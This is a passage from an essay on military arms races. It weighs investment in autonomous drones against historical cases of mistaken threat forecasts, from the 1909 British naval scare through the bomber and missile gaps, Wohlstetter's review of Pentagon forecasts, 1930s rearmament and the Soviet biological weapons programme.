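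Militaries can cut corners without an arms race, as the United States did with the V-22, which no foreign rival was racing to build. Fear of a rival adds to pressure that is already considerable. A hasty programme can also be slow. The F-35 went into production before its first test flight, yet the programme took decades.

Supporters of investment can reply that investment should include testing, and that weapons improve through use. The HF-1 performed badly at first, and the Ukrainian sergeant who spoke to DW credits its later success to the manufacturer's response to complaints. This reply is good when a drone won't leave its catapult, but much weaker when a drone attacks the wrong people. Ukraine can also learn quickly because it is at war every day, whereas a peacetime military that skips tests may not discover a fault until a crisis.

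A rushed weapon also protects less. In the example with a fixed 35 percent chance, building stops being worthwhile if an eighth of the loss would still occur despite the weapon. At 60 percent, building stays worthwhile until almost half of the loss would still occur. Haste is therefore easier to justify when the threat is more likely.

Speed on the battlefield is a separate danger. Scharre compares it to stock markets, where automated trading has caused "flash crashes" within minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading, but no regulator can halt a battle between two armies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is hard to count and its abilities are hard to judge, so both sides might enter a war believing that they would win. The paper is mainly about AI far more capable than anything in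 a drone, but targeting software also makes it hard to tell which side is stronger.

Proponents of investment argue that abstaining doesn't slow the enemy down. If a rival launches 10,000 drones, a defender who insists on approving each shot will lose. That justifies automatic defence of a ship or a base, which militaries have had against missiles for decades, but not letting machines decide to attack across a border, where a few extra minutes may be worth more to both sides than the advantage of firing first.

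Cheap weapons also spread. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. It notes that human skill, not AI, has spread from war zones so far. Ferguson would answer that the parts are already everywhere, so American restraint would achieve little. That is mostly true of airframes and explosives, but less true of reliable targeting software, which armies pay companies to develop and test. A cartel would find it easier to steal or buy that software than to write it.

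Finally, money spent on guided drones that sit in a warehouse might have bought fibre-optic drones or air defences instead. According to the German presentation, about 40 percent of one set of Helsing shipments was still in Ukraine's inventory in November 2025. Ferguson would use the same concern about spending to argue for autonomous drones, since many American weapons cost far more than the targets they destroy. But autonomous drones save money only if they replace more expensive weapons rather than adding to them.

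### Research, factories, defence or fielding

"Under-investment" can mean too little of several different things, and the argument supports some of them much better than others.

Research has the best support outside wartime. It costs little compared with a fleet, shortens the time a state would need to catch up, and can include the testing that hurried programmes skip. Its weakness is that a rival may mistake it for something larger.

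Production capacity is the hardest thing to create in an emergency, so the claim about catching up applies to it most strongly. A factory that makes ordinary drones can add guidance modules later, so building one now doesn't require a decision to build autonomous weapons. But rivals can see factories, and AVIC's new production lines show how spare capacity can look like a threat.

Counter-drone defence is useful whether or not the incoming drones are autonomous, and it threatens a rival's territory less than attack drones do. Varenikova (2026) reported in The New York Times that Ukrainian interceptors with AI guidance hit dozens of Russia's Shahed-type attack drones between November 2025 and June 2026. Even so, a rival may respond to better defences. Ukraine was shooting down 55 percent of Russia's faster jet-powered drones by September 2026. In *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*,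 Zoria (2026) reports President Zelenskyy's statement that Russian documents showed a plan to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027. The interceptors may explain only part of that plan, since Russia had other reasons to want more of these weapons.

A state that already faces autonomous weapons is right to field its own. If the rival is certain to have the weapon, the loss in the example is 12 from abstaining, 7 from research and 4 from building. A government at peace that puts the chance of the rival having it at 35 percent should stop at research. For the United States, the decision to field autonomous weapons depends less on whether China will have autonomous drones than on how soon a war over Taiwan might begin, because research and spare factories are little help to a state that has only weeks to use them.

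## Past races driven by mistaken forecasts

A government that arms before it knows what a rival will do is relying on a forecast, and some of the best-known forecasts were badly wrong. Britain in 1909, and the United States in the 1940s and 1950s, built major weapons faster because officials feared that a rival was ahead or soon would be. When the feared date came, the rival had far fewer of the weapons than predicted, or none. Only the forecast of a missile gap came close to being self-fulfilling, but the Soviet missiles arrived years late and for several reasons.

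### The naval scare of 1909

In early 1909 the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, expected Germany to have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912 and thought 21 possible, although Germany's published programme implied only 13. Dreadnoughts were a new type of large warship that had made older battleships obsolete. Germany had ten by the spring of 1912, according to Seligmann in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, and did not reach 21 until after war broke out in 1914.

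The Admiralty had good evidence that Germany's shipbuilding capacity was growing. British naval attachés in Berlin had toured German shipyards for years and had seen them expand. They also saw Krupp, Germany's main gunmaker, putting up huge new workshops, which mattered because heavy guns and their mountings took longer to make than hulls. In July 1908 the director of naval intelligence, Slade, concluded that Germany could soon lay down eight or nine battleships a year. The Admiralty put the British maximum at six. This caused little alarm at first, because officials understood that Germany could have this capacity without planning to use it.

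That autumn they learned that German yards already had orders for two ships not due to be ordered until April 1909. A Berlin newspaper printed the story and the new attaché confirmed it. Trevor Dawson, a manager at the arms company Vickers, then went to look. When the Schichau yard in Danzig refused to let him in, he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on the keel of a large battleship. Dawson also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour plate, for the second half of 1909, about as much as the main British arms firms together used in a year.

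The reports of early orders were true. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, admitted in March 1909 that it had promised the two contracts early, which he said was to get a better price. But he still expected the ships 36 months after the official date, and neither entered service early. The Admiralty had wrongly inferred that ships begun early would be finished early. Its informants had described the excellent yards and gun factories but missed the bottlenecks. The German navy kept changing its designs, and the companies that made nearly all its armour plate often delivered late. German yards needed 36 to 40 months to build a large ship, while Slade thought they could build one in little more than two years.

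The Admiralty also seems to have heard a harmless explanation. Philip Dumas, the previous attaché, later wrote that in August 1908 he had told the Admiralty the yards were starting early to keep their workers employed during a slump. A letter from Admiral Fisher, the head of the navy, written ten days after he met Dumas, supports this account.

Some historians suspect that the Admiralty exaggerated the threat to get more ships. Seligmann argues from private letters that its leaders believed what they said. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge, had been appointed to hold naval spending down and risked his career by reversing his position. But commercial interests did play a part. H. H. Mulliner, who managed a company that made naval guns, had been warning the Admiralty about Krupp since 1906. Officials distrusted him because he stood to profit, and wanted confirmation from "an unprejudiced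 source". Yet they trusted Dawson, a former naval officer whose company also stood to gain from a larger navy.

Britain ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908 and eight in 1909, four of which were contingent on what Germany did. According to a question put to McKenna in Hansard (1911), the record of parliamentary debates, the prime minister had justified those four solely by the possibility that Germany would have 17 ships. They raised the British total for 1912 from 16 to 20, but even without them Britain would have had six more than Germany. The other four are harder to attribute to the forecast because, as 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain 1898-1912* points out, Britain also built ships to meet its commitments around the world.

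The forecast could not have fulfilled itself by its deadline of spring 1912. The British government made its final decision on the extra ships in July 1909, and a German ship ordered in reply would have taken at least three years to build. Over the longer term, Germany mostly kept to its naval law of 1908, which called for four large ships a year until 1911 and two a year after that. An amendment in 1912 added three battleships, but it followed a crisis over Morocco that had angered the German public. British building may have made those three ships easier to justify, so the forecast was at most slightly self-reinforcing.

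The Admiralty's forecast of 17 German dreadnoughts was roughly right about the number of ships but expected them too soon. In March 1910 McKenna counted 13 finished or under construction, with four more due to be laid down in the next financial year (Hansard 1910).

### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, began largely because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and in 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. American officials worried that Germany might be two years ahead. According to the Nuclear Museum, unless they knew otherwise, they assumed that the best German scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of German industry.

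That assumption was very hard to disprove, because a lack of news about a German bomb could always mean that the Germans were good at keeping secrets. American secrecy made it even harder, since military intelligence officers weren't allowed to know anything about atomic energy and so could not judge German progress.

By the end of 1942 the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and they never built an industrial programme like the American one. The Americans learned this in November 1944, when the Alsos mission, a team sent to Europe to investigate German atomic research, captured documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was far behind even in reactor research. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, later called the evidence irrefutable and noted that it came eight months before the first American test (quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission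 seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*).

The Manhattan Project continued even after the estimate of the German programme had fallen almost to nothing. The war with Japan would last another nine months, and most of the plants for making the bomb material already existed. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left because the original reason for the work had gone. Fear of Germany therefore explains the project's start much better than its completion.

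Germany never built a bomb, so the forecast did not fulfil itself, but the Soviet Union did build one. Its spies had reported on the Allied work since 1941, and it started a small programme during the war. After the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, Stalin made the Soviet bomb a top priority. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949. Houghton writes in a doctoral thesis on American atomic intelligence that the consensus in Washington had been that 1953 was the earliest probable date.

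The Soviet Union would very likely have built an atomic bomb eventually, since any country with good physicists could see that one was possible. The American project sped this up by proving that a bomb would work and producing a design that spies could steal. So a mistaken forecast about one country can speed up a race with another. American drones bought for a possible war with China could similarly speed up a race with Russia.

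### The bomber gap

In March 1956 American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 700 heavy bombers by mid-1959. They expected 400 Bisons, a jet bomber similar to the American B-52, and 300 propeller-driven Bears, up from about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears at the start of 1956. A year earlier they had forecast nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960, according to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022). CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history that reprints the 1956 estimate, reports that the Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service.

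Part of the mistake came from an air display in Moscow in 1955. Ten Bison bombers, probably all that existed, flew past the reviewing stand more than once in different formations, and foreign observers thought there were at least 20. Analysts knew that an air force can never fly all its aircraft on one day, so they concluded that there might be 40. They then assumed that a factory that had made so many so quickly would keep making them.

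Analysts also assumed that Soviet leaders would want what American leaders wanted, which is known as mirror-imaging. The United States had moved from medium bombers to a large fleet of heavy ones, and The Strategy Bridge argues that analysts expected the Soviet Union to do the same despite its lack of experience with long-range bombing. The analysts did warn that the evidence was incomplete and that they were relying partly on "judgments of how Soviet leaders may assess their future requirements". They also mentioned that the Soviet Union might concentrate on missiles instead, which it did.

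In the summer of 1956 American U-2 spy planes flew over the Soviet Union for the first time, and their photographs disproved the U.S. Air Force's claim that there were almost 100 Bison bombers (CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*). The forecasts took longer to come down. According to *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, a White House paper by the president's son, analysts in 1957 expected the Soviet Union to have 250 to 450 heavy bombers and tankers in 1959, and a year later they expected 100 to 150.

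In 1956 Congress voted more money for bombers than President Eisenhower had requested, and by 1962 Boeing had built 744 B-52s. The forecast can explain only some of these bombers. The United States already relied on bombers to deliver its nuclear weapons, and supporters of air power had wanted more of them before they could cite a Soviet fleet as a reason. In January 1948, seven years before the Moscow display, an official commission called for 120 more bombers than President Truman wanted (Arms Control Wonk, 2012).

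The Soviets did not respond by building the predicted bombers, so the forecast remained wrong. The Soviet Union never considered the Bison satisfactory, and it had ordered work on its first intercontinental missile in 1954, before the display and the American reaction to it. If the display was meant to frighten the United States, it backfired, because it helped enlarge the American bomber fleet that the Soviet Union had to defend against.

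### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within weeks it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. Four months later CIA analysts accepted his claim as fact.

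*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, compares a forecast that the intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union had.

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Main forecast | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 185 | 385 | 640 |

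The analysts based the low end of their forecast on the output of one missile factory and the high end on two. They also saw that the Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, and assumed it would deploy the missile widely. But the SS-6 was enormous and could not stay fueled for long. Soviet leaders apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile. They had put much more effort into weapons that could reach Europe. The September 1961 intelligence estimate in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles and acknowledges that Soviet planners wanted more of these than the analysts had supposed.

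By 1960 some analysts were puzzled by how little they could find. They calculated from American experience that a force of 500 ICBMs might require up to 500,000 construction workers, and they saw no sign of them. In August the agencies still could not positively identify a single operational launch site outside the test range (State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*). In this case, the assumption that the Soviets worked as Americans did pointed towards the truth. The Air Force replied that the search had missed the sites. That was hard to check because U-2 flights had stopped after 1 May, when the Soviet Union shot down a plane on its way to photograph suspected sites.

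The disagreement followed the interests of the armed services. For mid-1963 the Air Force, which operated the American bombers and ICBMs, predicted 700 Soviet launchers. The head of the CIA favoured 400, and the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, predicted 200. Parkinson and Potter write that the estimate's 36 dissenting footnotes supported "the short-term interests of the individual services". Budgets can't fully explain the forecasts, though, because even the Army and Navy's figure was more than twice the true number.

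The first usable satellite photographs came in August 1960. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel working for American and British intelligence, reported that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force hardly existed. By September this evidence had led the American intelligence agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. They predicted 75 to 125 for mid-1963, while the Air Force predicted about 250. The actual number was 91.

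President Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Soon after taking office in January 1961, he tripled the rate at which the United States built submarines for Polaris missiles and doubled the production capacity for Minuteman, its new ICBM. His administration kept this plan after the gap disappeared. The defense secretary, Robert McNamara, described the plan as a hedge in case the Soviet Union later used its factories to build a large force, although a real hedge would have kept the production capacity without fielding all the missiles. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs.

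Official forecasts were only partly to blame for the alarm over the missile gap. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that they contributed to the alarm but did not cause it, and puts more weight on the effect of Soviet missile tests and space flights on officials, legislators and the public. The CIA was defending its own record, but people with radios could pick up Sputnik's signal for themselves. The Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes also began under Eisenhower, so the forecasts could at most have made them larger and faster.

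### Would the Soviet missiles have come anyway?

In October 1972 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 1,527 ICBM launchers, more than three times the highest number in the main forecast for 1963. If the Soviet Union built those missiles in response to Kennedy's, the mistaken forecast helped produce a Soviet arsenal larger than the one predicted.

Many histories say that fear of the American nuclear build-up drove the Soviet one. A textbook chapter, Macmillan's *The Arms Race and the Nuclear Brink*, explains that the Soviet Union stepped up its programme because it feared Kennedy's build-up would let the United States destroy Soviet missiles in a first strike. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents interviews that a Pentagon contractor carried out around the end of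 the Cold War. Virtually all the Soviet interviewees thought the United States was preparing to strike first. They also said their side wanted more ICBMs because it believed the Americans were trying to stay ahead.

John Hines, who directed that study, however, argues in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995) that the Soviet build-up was relatively unresponsive to American actions because the defence industry largely decided how many weapons to make. Interviewees described factories that delivered more missiles than the armed forces had asked for and managers who resisted cuts because workers would lose their jobs.

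In *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) find no case in which the United States was the main cause of an arms race. They quote Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, who told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". But their study begins in the late 1960s, so it leaves out the years in which Soviet leaders decided to expand. They also accept that each side took account of the other's weapons.

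Hines and the historians who emphasise fear rely partly on the same interviews, and the two explanations are compatible. Fear of the United States could have persuaded Soviet leaders to pay for a large force, while the factories made it larger than the generals wanted. The interviews are imperfect evidence, because officials were recalling decisions from decades earlier and some of the generals plainly resented the industrialists. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely convinced that industry had so much power.

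The Soviet Union would probably have built several hundred missiles even without the American build-up. Work on its second generation of ICBMs probably began in about 1958, well before Kennedy took office. Penkovsky warned in 1961 that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, and in September of that year the American agencies still believed it wanted several hundred.

The growth of the Soviet force from several hundred ICBMs to 1,500 looks more like a response to the American buildup. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, the leaders who overthrew Khrushchev in 1964 ended his restraint on military spending and were willing to make sacrifices to match or exceed the American missile force. If they wanted to match it, a smaller American force should have led them to aim for fewer missiles. But the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had given them another reason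 to want more, by showing how weak their position was. They also kept building after passing the American total of 1,054 ICBMs, which is easier to explain by the power of the factories or a wish for superiority than by a wish to catch up.

The forecast of a missile gap was wrong when analysts made it, but it probably became self-reinforcing. It must have caused less of the Soviet build-up than American missiles did as a whole, since the United States would have built many of those missiles anyway. If, for illustration, the forecast accounted for a third of the 1,054 American ICBMs, and the Soviet Union added one missile for every two American ones, the forecast would explain about 350 American missiles and 175 Soviet ones, which is roughly a ninth of the Soviet force in 1972. No one knows the real proportions, but the effect shrinks at each step unless the rival reacts very strongly.

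### Why the estimates ran too high

Analysts in these cases had a reason to overestimate threats even when they had no budget to protect. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes how American analysts leaned towards the most plausible worst case, because underestimating a serious threat could lead to disaster and defeat. The same imbalance between the risks of underestimating and overestimating leads a government in a stag hunt to build weapons on a doubtful forecast. But that imbalance should be weighed when the government decides whether to build, and it is counted twice if analysts have already raised their estimate to allow for it.

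In the earlier stag-hunt example, the threshold for building was a 30 percent chance of a rival programme, which already allowed for the harm of being caught without the weapon. Suppose the analysts believe the chance is 20 percent but report 35 percent to be safe. The government will build, although it would have waited if they had reported 20 percent. If a minister then adds another margin, the analysts' original belief has little effect on the decision.

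Planners can also make forecasts without asking what a rival wants. In 1909 Gerald Spicer, a British Foreign Office official, wrote that what mattered was what the Germans "can do when the need arises", whatever they said they intended. Robert Work gave the Pentagon much the same advice in 2015. It is sensible advice about what to prepare for, but it leads planners to predict a new fleet whenever a rival builds a factory.

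Basing a forecast on a rival's intentions doesn't make it accurate without evidence of those intentions. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that there was no missile gap, because the agencies now considered what the Soviets intended to do and not just what they could do. Senators suspected a trick, and Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the hearing a week later, wanted to know why the standard had changed. The new forecast for mid-1961 was still 35 to 50 times too high, because analysts knew as little about Soviet intentions as about the launch sites.

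Khrushchev's bluff that he was mass-producing missiles worked because the Soviet Union was closed to foreigners and because the claim fitted what many Americans already believed after Sputnik. By June 1961 the CIA (1961) acknowledged that its missile figures relied much more on indirect evidence than its bomber figures did, since it had good information about bomber production.

U-2 photographs of airfields and satellite photographs of launch sites finally corrected the Cold War errors by showing whether the weapons were there. A photograph cannot show whether a drone chooses its own targets, so a mistaken forecast about autonomous weapons might last much longer than the belief in a missile gap did.

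These four cases are famous because the mistakes were so large, so they can't show how often governments overestimate their rivals. American officials also underestimated a rival. In 1965 McNamara saw no sign that the Soviet Union wanted a nuclear force as large as the American one, according to *The Decade of Détente* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

| Case | Forecast | Reality | Weapons partly due to the forecast | What happened next | Result of the test |
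|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval scare, 1909 | 17 to 21 German dreadnoughts by spring 1912 | 10 | Four extra British dreadnoughts | Germany mostly kept to its programme and added three battleships in 1912 | False, at most slightly self-reinforcing |
| German bomb | Germany perhaps two years ahead | No industrial programme | The first atomic bombs | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 | False about Germany, but sped up another rival |
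| Bomber gap | About 700 Soviet heavy bombers by mid-1959 | Fewer than 100 Bisons ever built, about 100 Bears in service | Some of the 744 B-52s | The Soviet Union concentrated on missiles | False |
| Missile gap | 140 to 200 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1961 | 4 | Some of the 1,054 American ICBMs and the Polaris submarines | The Soviet Union had about 1,500 ICBM launchers by 1972 | False at the time, probably self-reinforcing later |

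## Past cases in which forecasts did not drive the race

Robert McNamara, who had kept Kennedy's missile plan after the missile gap disappeared, later gave the best-known statement of the view that such fears drive arms races. On 18 September 1967 he told editors in San Francisco that American and Soviet moves "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". In 1974 the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter checked the Pentagon's forecasts of Soviet forces against the outcomes and found that most had been too low. German rearmament in the 1930s and the Soviet biological weapons programme are even harder to blame on forecasts, although false beliefs about the United States may have played some part in the Soviet programme.

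### McNamara's rule

Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) reprints the main passage of McNamara's speech. He included "realistically potential actions" among the triggers, so a forecast alone could start the process. For example, he said that if the United States built a heavy missile defence, the Soviet Union would have a strong motive to add enough missiles to cancel it out. But the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) records that he announced a missile defence against China in the same speech.

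In *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (1967), McNamara also said that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case". American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and he said that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Part of the surplus was insurance against a surprise attack. But in December 1962 he had advised Kennedy to buy twice what any reasonable person would say the country needed. In a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he proposed adjusting American forces to offset "actual or potential changes" in Soviet forces. His proposals included Minuteman missiles with three separately aimed warheads each.

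McNamara's account is good evidence about the American half of the process, which he ran, but weaker evidence about the Soviet half, because he had to guess why Soviet leaders built what they did.

### Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

In *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) tested the belief that the United States regularly overestimated Soviet forces. He went through the defense secretaries' annual statements from 1962 on and collected every long-range forecast of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that he could check by mid-1972. He preferred these statements to intelligence estimates because the secretaries gave precise figures and used them to justify weapons programmes.

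Each forecast had a low and a high figure. The middle of the range was too high in only two of 51 cases, and in 42 even the high figure was below the actual number.

| Soviet weapons | Forecasts | Middle estimate too high | Middle estimate as a share of the real total, on average | Predicted growth as a share of real growth, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 67% | 33% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 74% | 47% |
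| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 91% | Not calculated |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 77% | Not calculated |

The last column leaves out missiles that the Soviet Union had finished or begun building when the forecast came out, since counting those took little foresight. In January 1968, for example, the Pentagon reported that Soviet ICBM launchers had increased from 340 to 720 in a year and predicted the growth would slow. By late 1972 there were more than 1,500.

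Wohlstetter thought that officials had overcorrected after the missile gap. They also tended to assume that Soviet leaders shared the popular American view that a country needs only enough missiles to destroy some of its enemy's cities. Mirror-imaging had led analysts to expect too many Soviet bombers in 1956, and it later led them to expect too few missiles. While the American lead was still three or four to one, The New Republic wrote that the Russians seemed to have "dropped right out of the arms race".

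This evidence is weaker than 51 independent forecasts would be, because one wrong assumption could produce many errors. A single annual statement could contain several forecasts, and all 11 for ICBMs concern the same build-up. Another 25 are about bombers, where the mistake was to expect the Soviet Union to retire old aircraft faster than it did. Even so, the results rule out the idea that American officials always overestimated future Soviet forces.

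American spending on these forces was falling as well. Wohlstetter (1974) showed in *Rivals, But No "Race"* that the strategic budget, in 1974 dollars, exceeded $19 billion in three peak years between 1956 and 1961 and was down to $6.77 billion by 1974, an average fall of about 8 percent a year after 1961. By 1972 the arsenal's total explosive power was two-fifths of its peak. Soviet strategic spending rose steadily over the same period, roughly in line with the Soviet economy, and Wohlstetter saw no sense in calling it a race when the two sides were moving in different directions.

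However, the United States may still have been competing while its budget fell. Missiles cost most while a country is building them, and the United States had finished building its ICBM force by 1967. It had also saved money by retiring nearly 1,500 medium bombers and most of its air defences. Soviet leaders who wanted to match the American force still had to match the missiles that remained in its silos.

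Wohlstetter also questioned whether an exaggerated forecast must lead to more weapons. A government that expects a huge enemy force may decide that responding is hopeless. McNamara rejected a full missile defence of American cities largely because the Soviet Union could overwhelm it. An underestimate can also raise spending. In the 1950s the United States paid for massive air defences, partly because influential studies assumed that it would not face ICBMs until the late 1960s.

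### Which forecasts count

In the same issue as Wohlstetter's second article, Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, and Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, replied that he had chosen the wrong forecasts. They denied that analysts believed in "invariable" overestimation. They argued that Americans were slow to believe that the Soviet Union could develop a new weapon, then too quick to expect mass production, and then surprised when production continued for so long. The ICBM figures showed only the last of these mistakes.

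They also objected that he had counted missiles but ignored their quality. American officials had expected the Soviet Union to have accurate missiles with several warheads earlier than it did, and had used that threat to justify a missile defence. In 1967 and 1968 McNamara told Congress to plan for Soviet missile defences around major cities by the early 1970s, which was at least part of the official case for putting several warheads on each American missile. The Soviet Union built such defences only around Moscow. McNamara also warned that China might test a long-range missile in 1967, but by Halperin and Stone's account no test took place until 1973.

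Later evidence supports the critics on the quality of Soviet forces. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) used Soviet archives to show that American analysts had greatly overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of their silos. Some projections put the Soviet ICBM force at as many as 14,000 warheads by the mid-1980s, far more than it ever carried.

Paul Nitze, a former deputy defense secretary, gave a mixed example. He recalled that American analysts had once expected about 2,000 long-range Soviet interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 there were fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. The United States had meanwhile fitted its missiles with multiple warheads, partly to get through the expected defences, and Soviet planners concluded that their system could not stop so many. The forecast was therefore a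 suicidal prophecy, because the American response to it helped persuade the Soviet Union not to build the expected force. But it may also have sped up a race in warheads. The Soviet Union deployed its first multiple-warhead missile in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year, according to Podvig. Arms Control Wonk also describes action and reaction as especially pronounced in this period.

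Several of the forecasts that officials used to justify new American weapons were too high, while their forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were too low. The low forecasts are a serious problem for the self-fulfilling view. Between 1965 and 1972 the Soviet Union built far more ICBMs than American officials expected, so their expectations at the time cannot have caused the increase. If the United States contributed, it did so mainly through missiles it had already built or ordered, some of which did result from an earlier overestimate of Soviet missile numbers, the "missile gap".

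Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed with Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but still found belief in a nuclear race "not unreasonable", partly because each country was "almost desperately attentive" to the other's programmes. This strongly supports the observation step, but a government can watch a rival closely and still build what it had already planned.

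### Britain and Germany in the 1930s

Wohlstetter remarked that one side may fear an arms race more than the other, and cited Britain and Germany in the 1930s. British ministers badly wanted to avoid another naval race like the one before 1914, and Adolf Hitler took advantage of this.

The 1919 peace treaty banned German submarines and military aircraft and kept the German navy small. In the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of June 1935, Britain accepted a German surface fleet of up to 35 percent of its own tonnage. Germany could also have submarines up to 45 percent of the British total, or up to 100 percent in some circumstances. The Admiralty favored the agreement because it expected Germany to build ships anyway, a ceiling would make planning easier, and Britain also had to prepare for a possible war with Japan. But the agreement excused a breach of the 1919 treaty and angered France, Britain's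 main partner against Germany. Germany then lied about the size of its ships, declaring the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons but building it at more than 41,000. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939.

When war broke out that September, the German surface fleet was still well below the 35 percent limit, because German shipyards could not build faster. The agreement therefore restrained Germany very little, and its main benefit to Hitler was political. There is no sign that a British forecast caused the build-up. German rearmament was under way before Britain began to expand its air force in 1934, and it served Hitler's plans to take territory by force. In the terms of the models, Germany was a dominant type, and anyone in London who predicted in 1933 that it would rearm was correct.

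British estimates of German air power were much less reliable. In November 1934 Stanley Baldwin, who became prime minister the following year, told Parliament that Britain would still have a lead of nearly 50 percent in Europe a year later. In March 1935 Hitler told visiting British ministers that Germany had already caught up. Hitler was bluffing, but the German air force was growing faster than Baldwin had said, and in May Baldwin admitted his mistake.

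British officials then overestimated the danger. In 1937 planners thought that 60 days of German bombing might kill 600,000 people, about ten times the number of British civilians killed by German air attacks during the whole of the Second World War. In September 1938 a German air force study concluded that the air force lacked the means for a decisive campaign against Britain.

Fear of bombing was one reason Britain gave way to Hitler over Czechoslovakia in September 1938, which fits Wohlstetter's point that an inflated threat can discourage a response. The same fear helped win money for the radar and fighters that Britain needed when Germany attacked in 1940. The exaggerated forecast had large effects in Britain, some harmful and some useful, but it did not create the German air force.

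To judge whether it was repeating the mistake of 1909, the British government needed to know what Germany wanted, which better counts of aircraft would not have shown. Hitler had published his ambition to conquer land in eastern Europe ten years before the naval agreement, but many British politicians doubted that he would act on it.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its offensive biological weapons programme. The country destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning the weapons in April 1972. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their own programme a few months earlier, and this programme violated the treaty from the day the treaty came into force in 1975. The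 programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, and also had seven or eight standby plants that together could have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

This looks like a clear failure of restraint. There was also no American threat when the programme began in 1928, since by Leitenberg's account no other country had such a programme then.

But many people in the programme heard that the American renunciation was a sham. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that scientists in secret laboratories had to attend briefings where the KGB told them the United States was still developing the weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories that were being turned over to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. In 1970 an American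 military journal had published an article about weapons that might harm only certain ethnic groups. Such an article would almost always have had official approval in the Soviet Union, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers probably assumed the same was true in the United States.

The FBI and the U.S. Army made matters worse. They had been feeding the Soviet Union false information about chemical and biological research since 1965, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of the year, months before the Soviet decision to expand.

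Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that this deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. But Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that, according to the history he wrote with Zilinskas, Soviet officials appear at least to have made more of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed that the United States was doing so. The two findings are compatible, because a false report could raise the output of one weapon in a programme that would have existed anyway.

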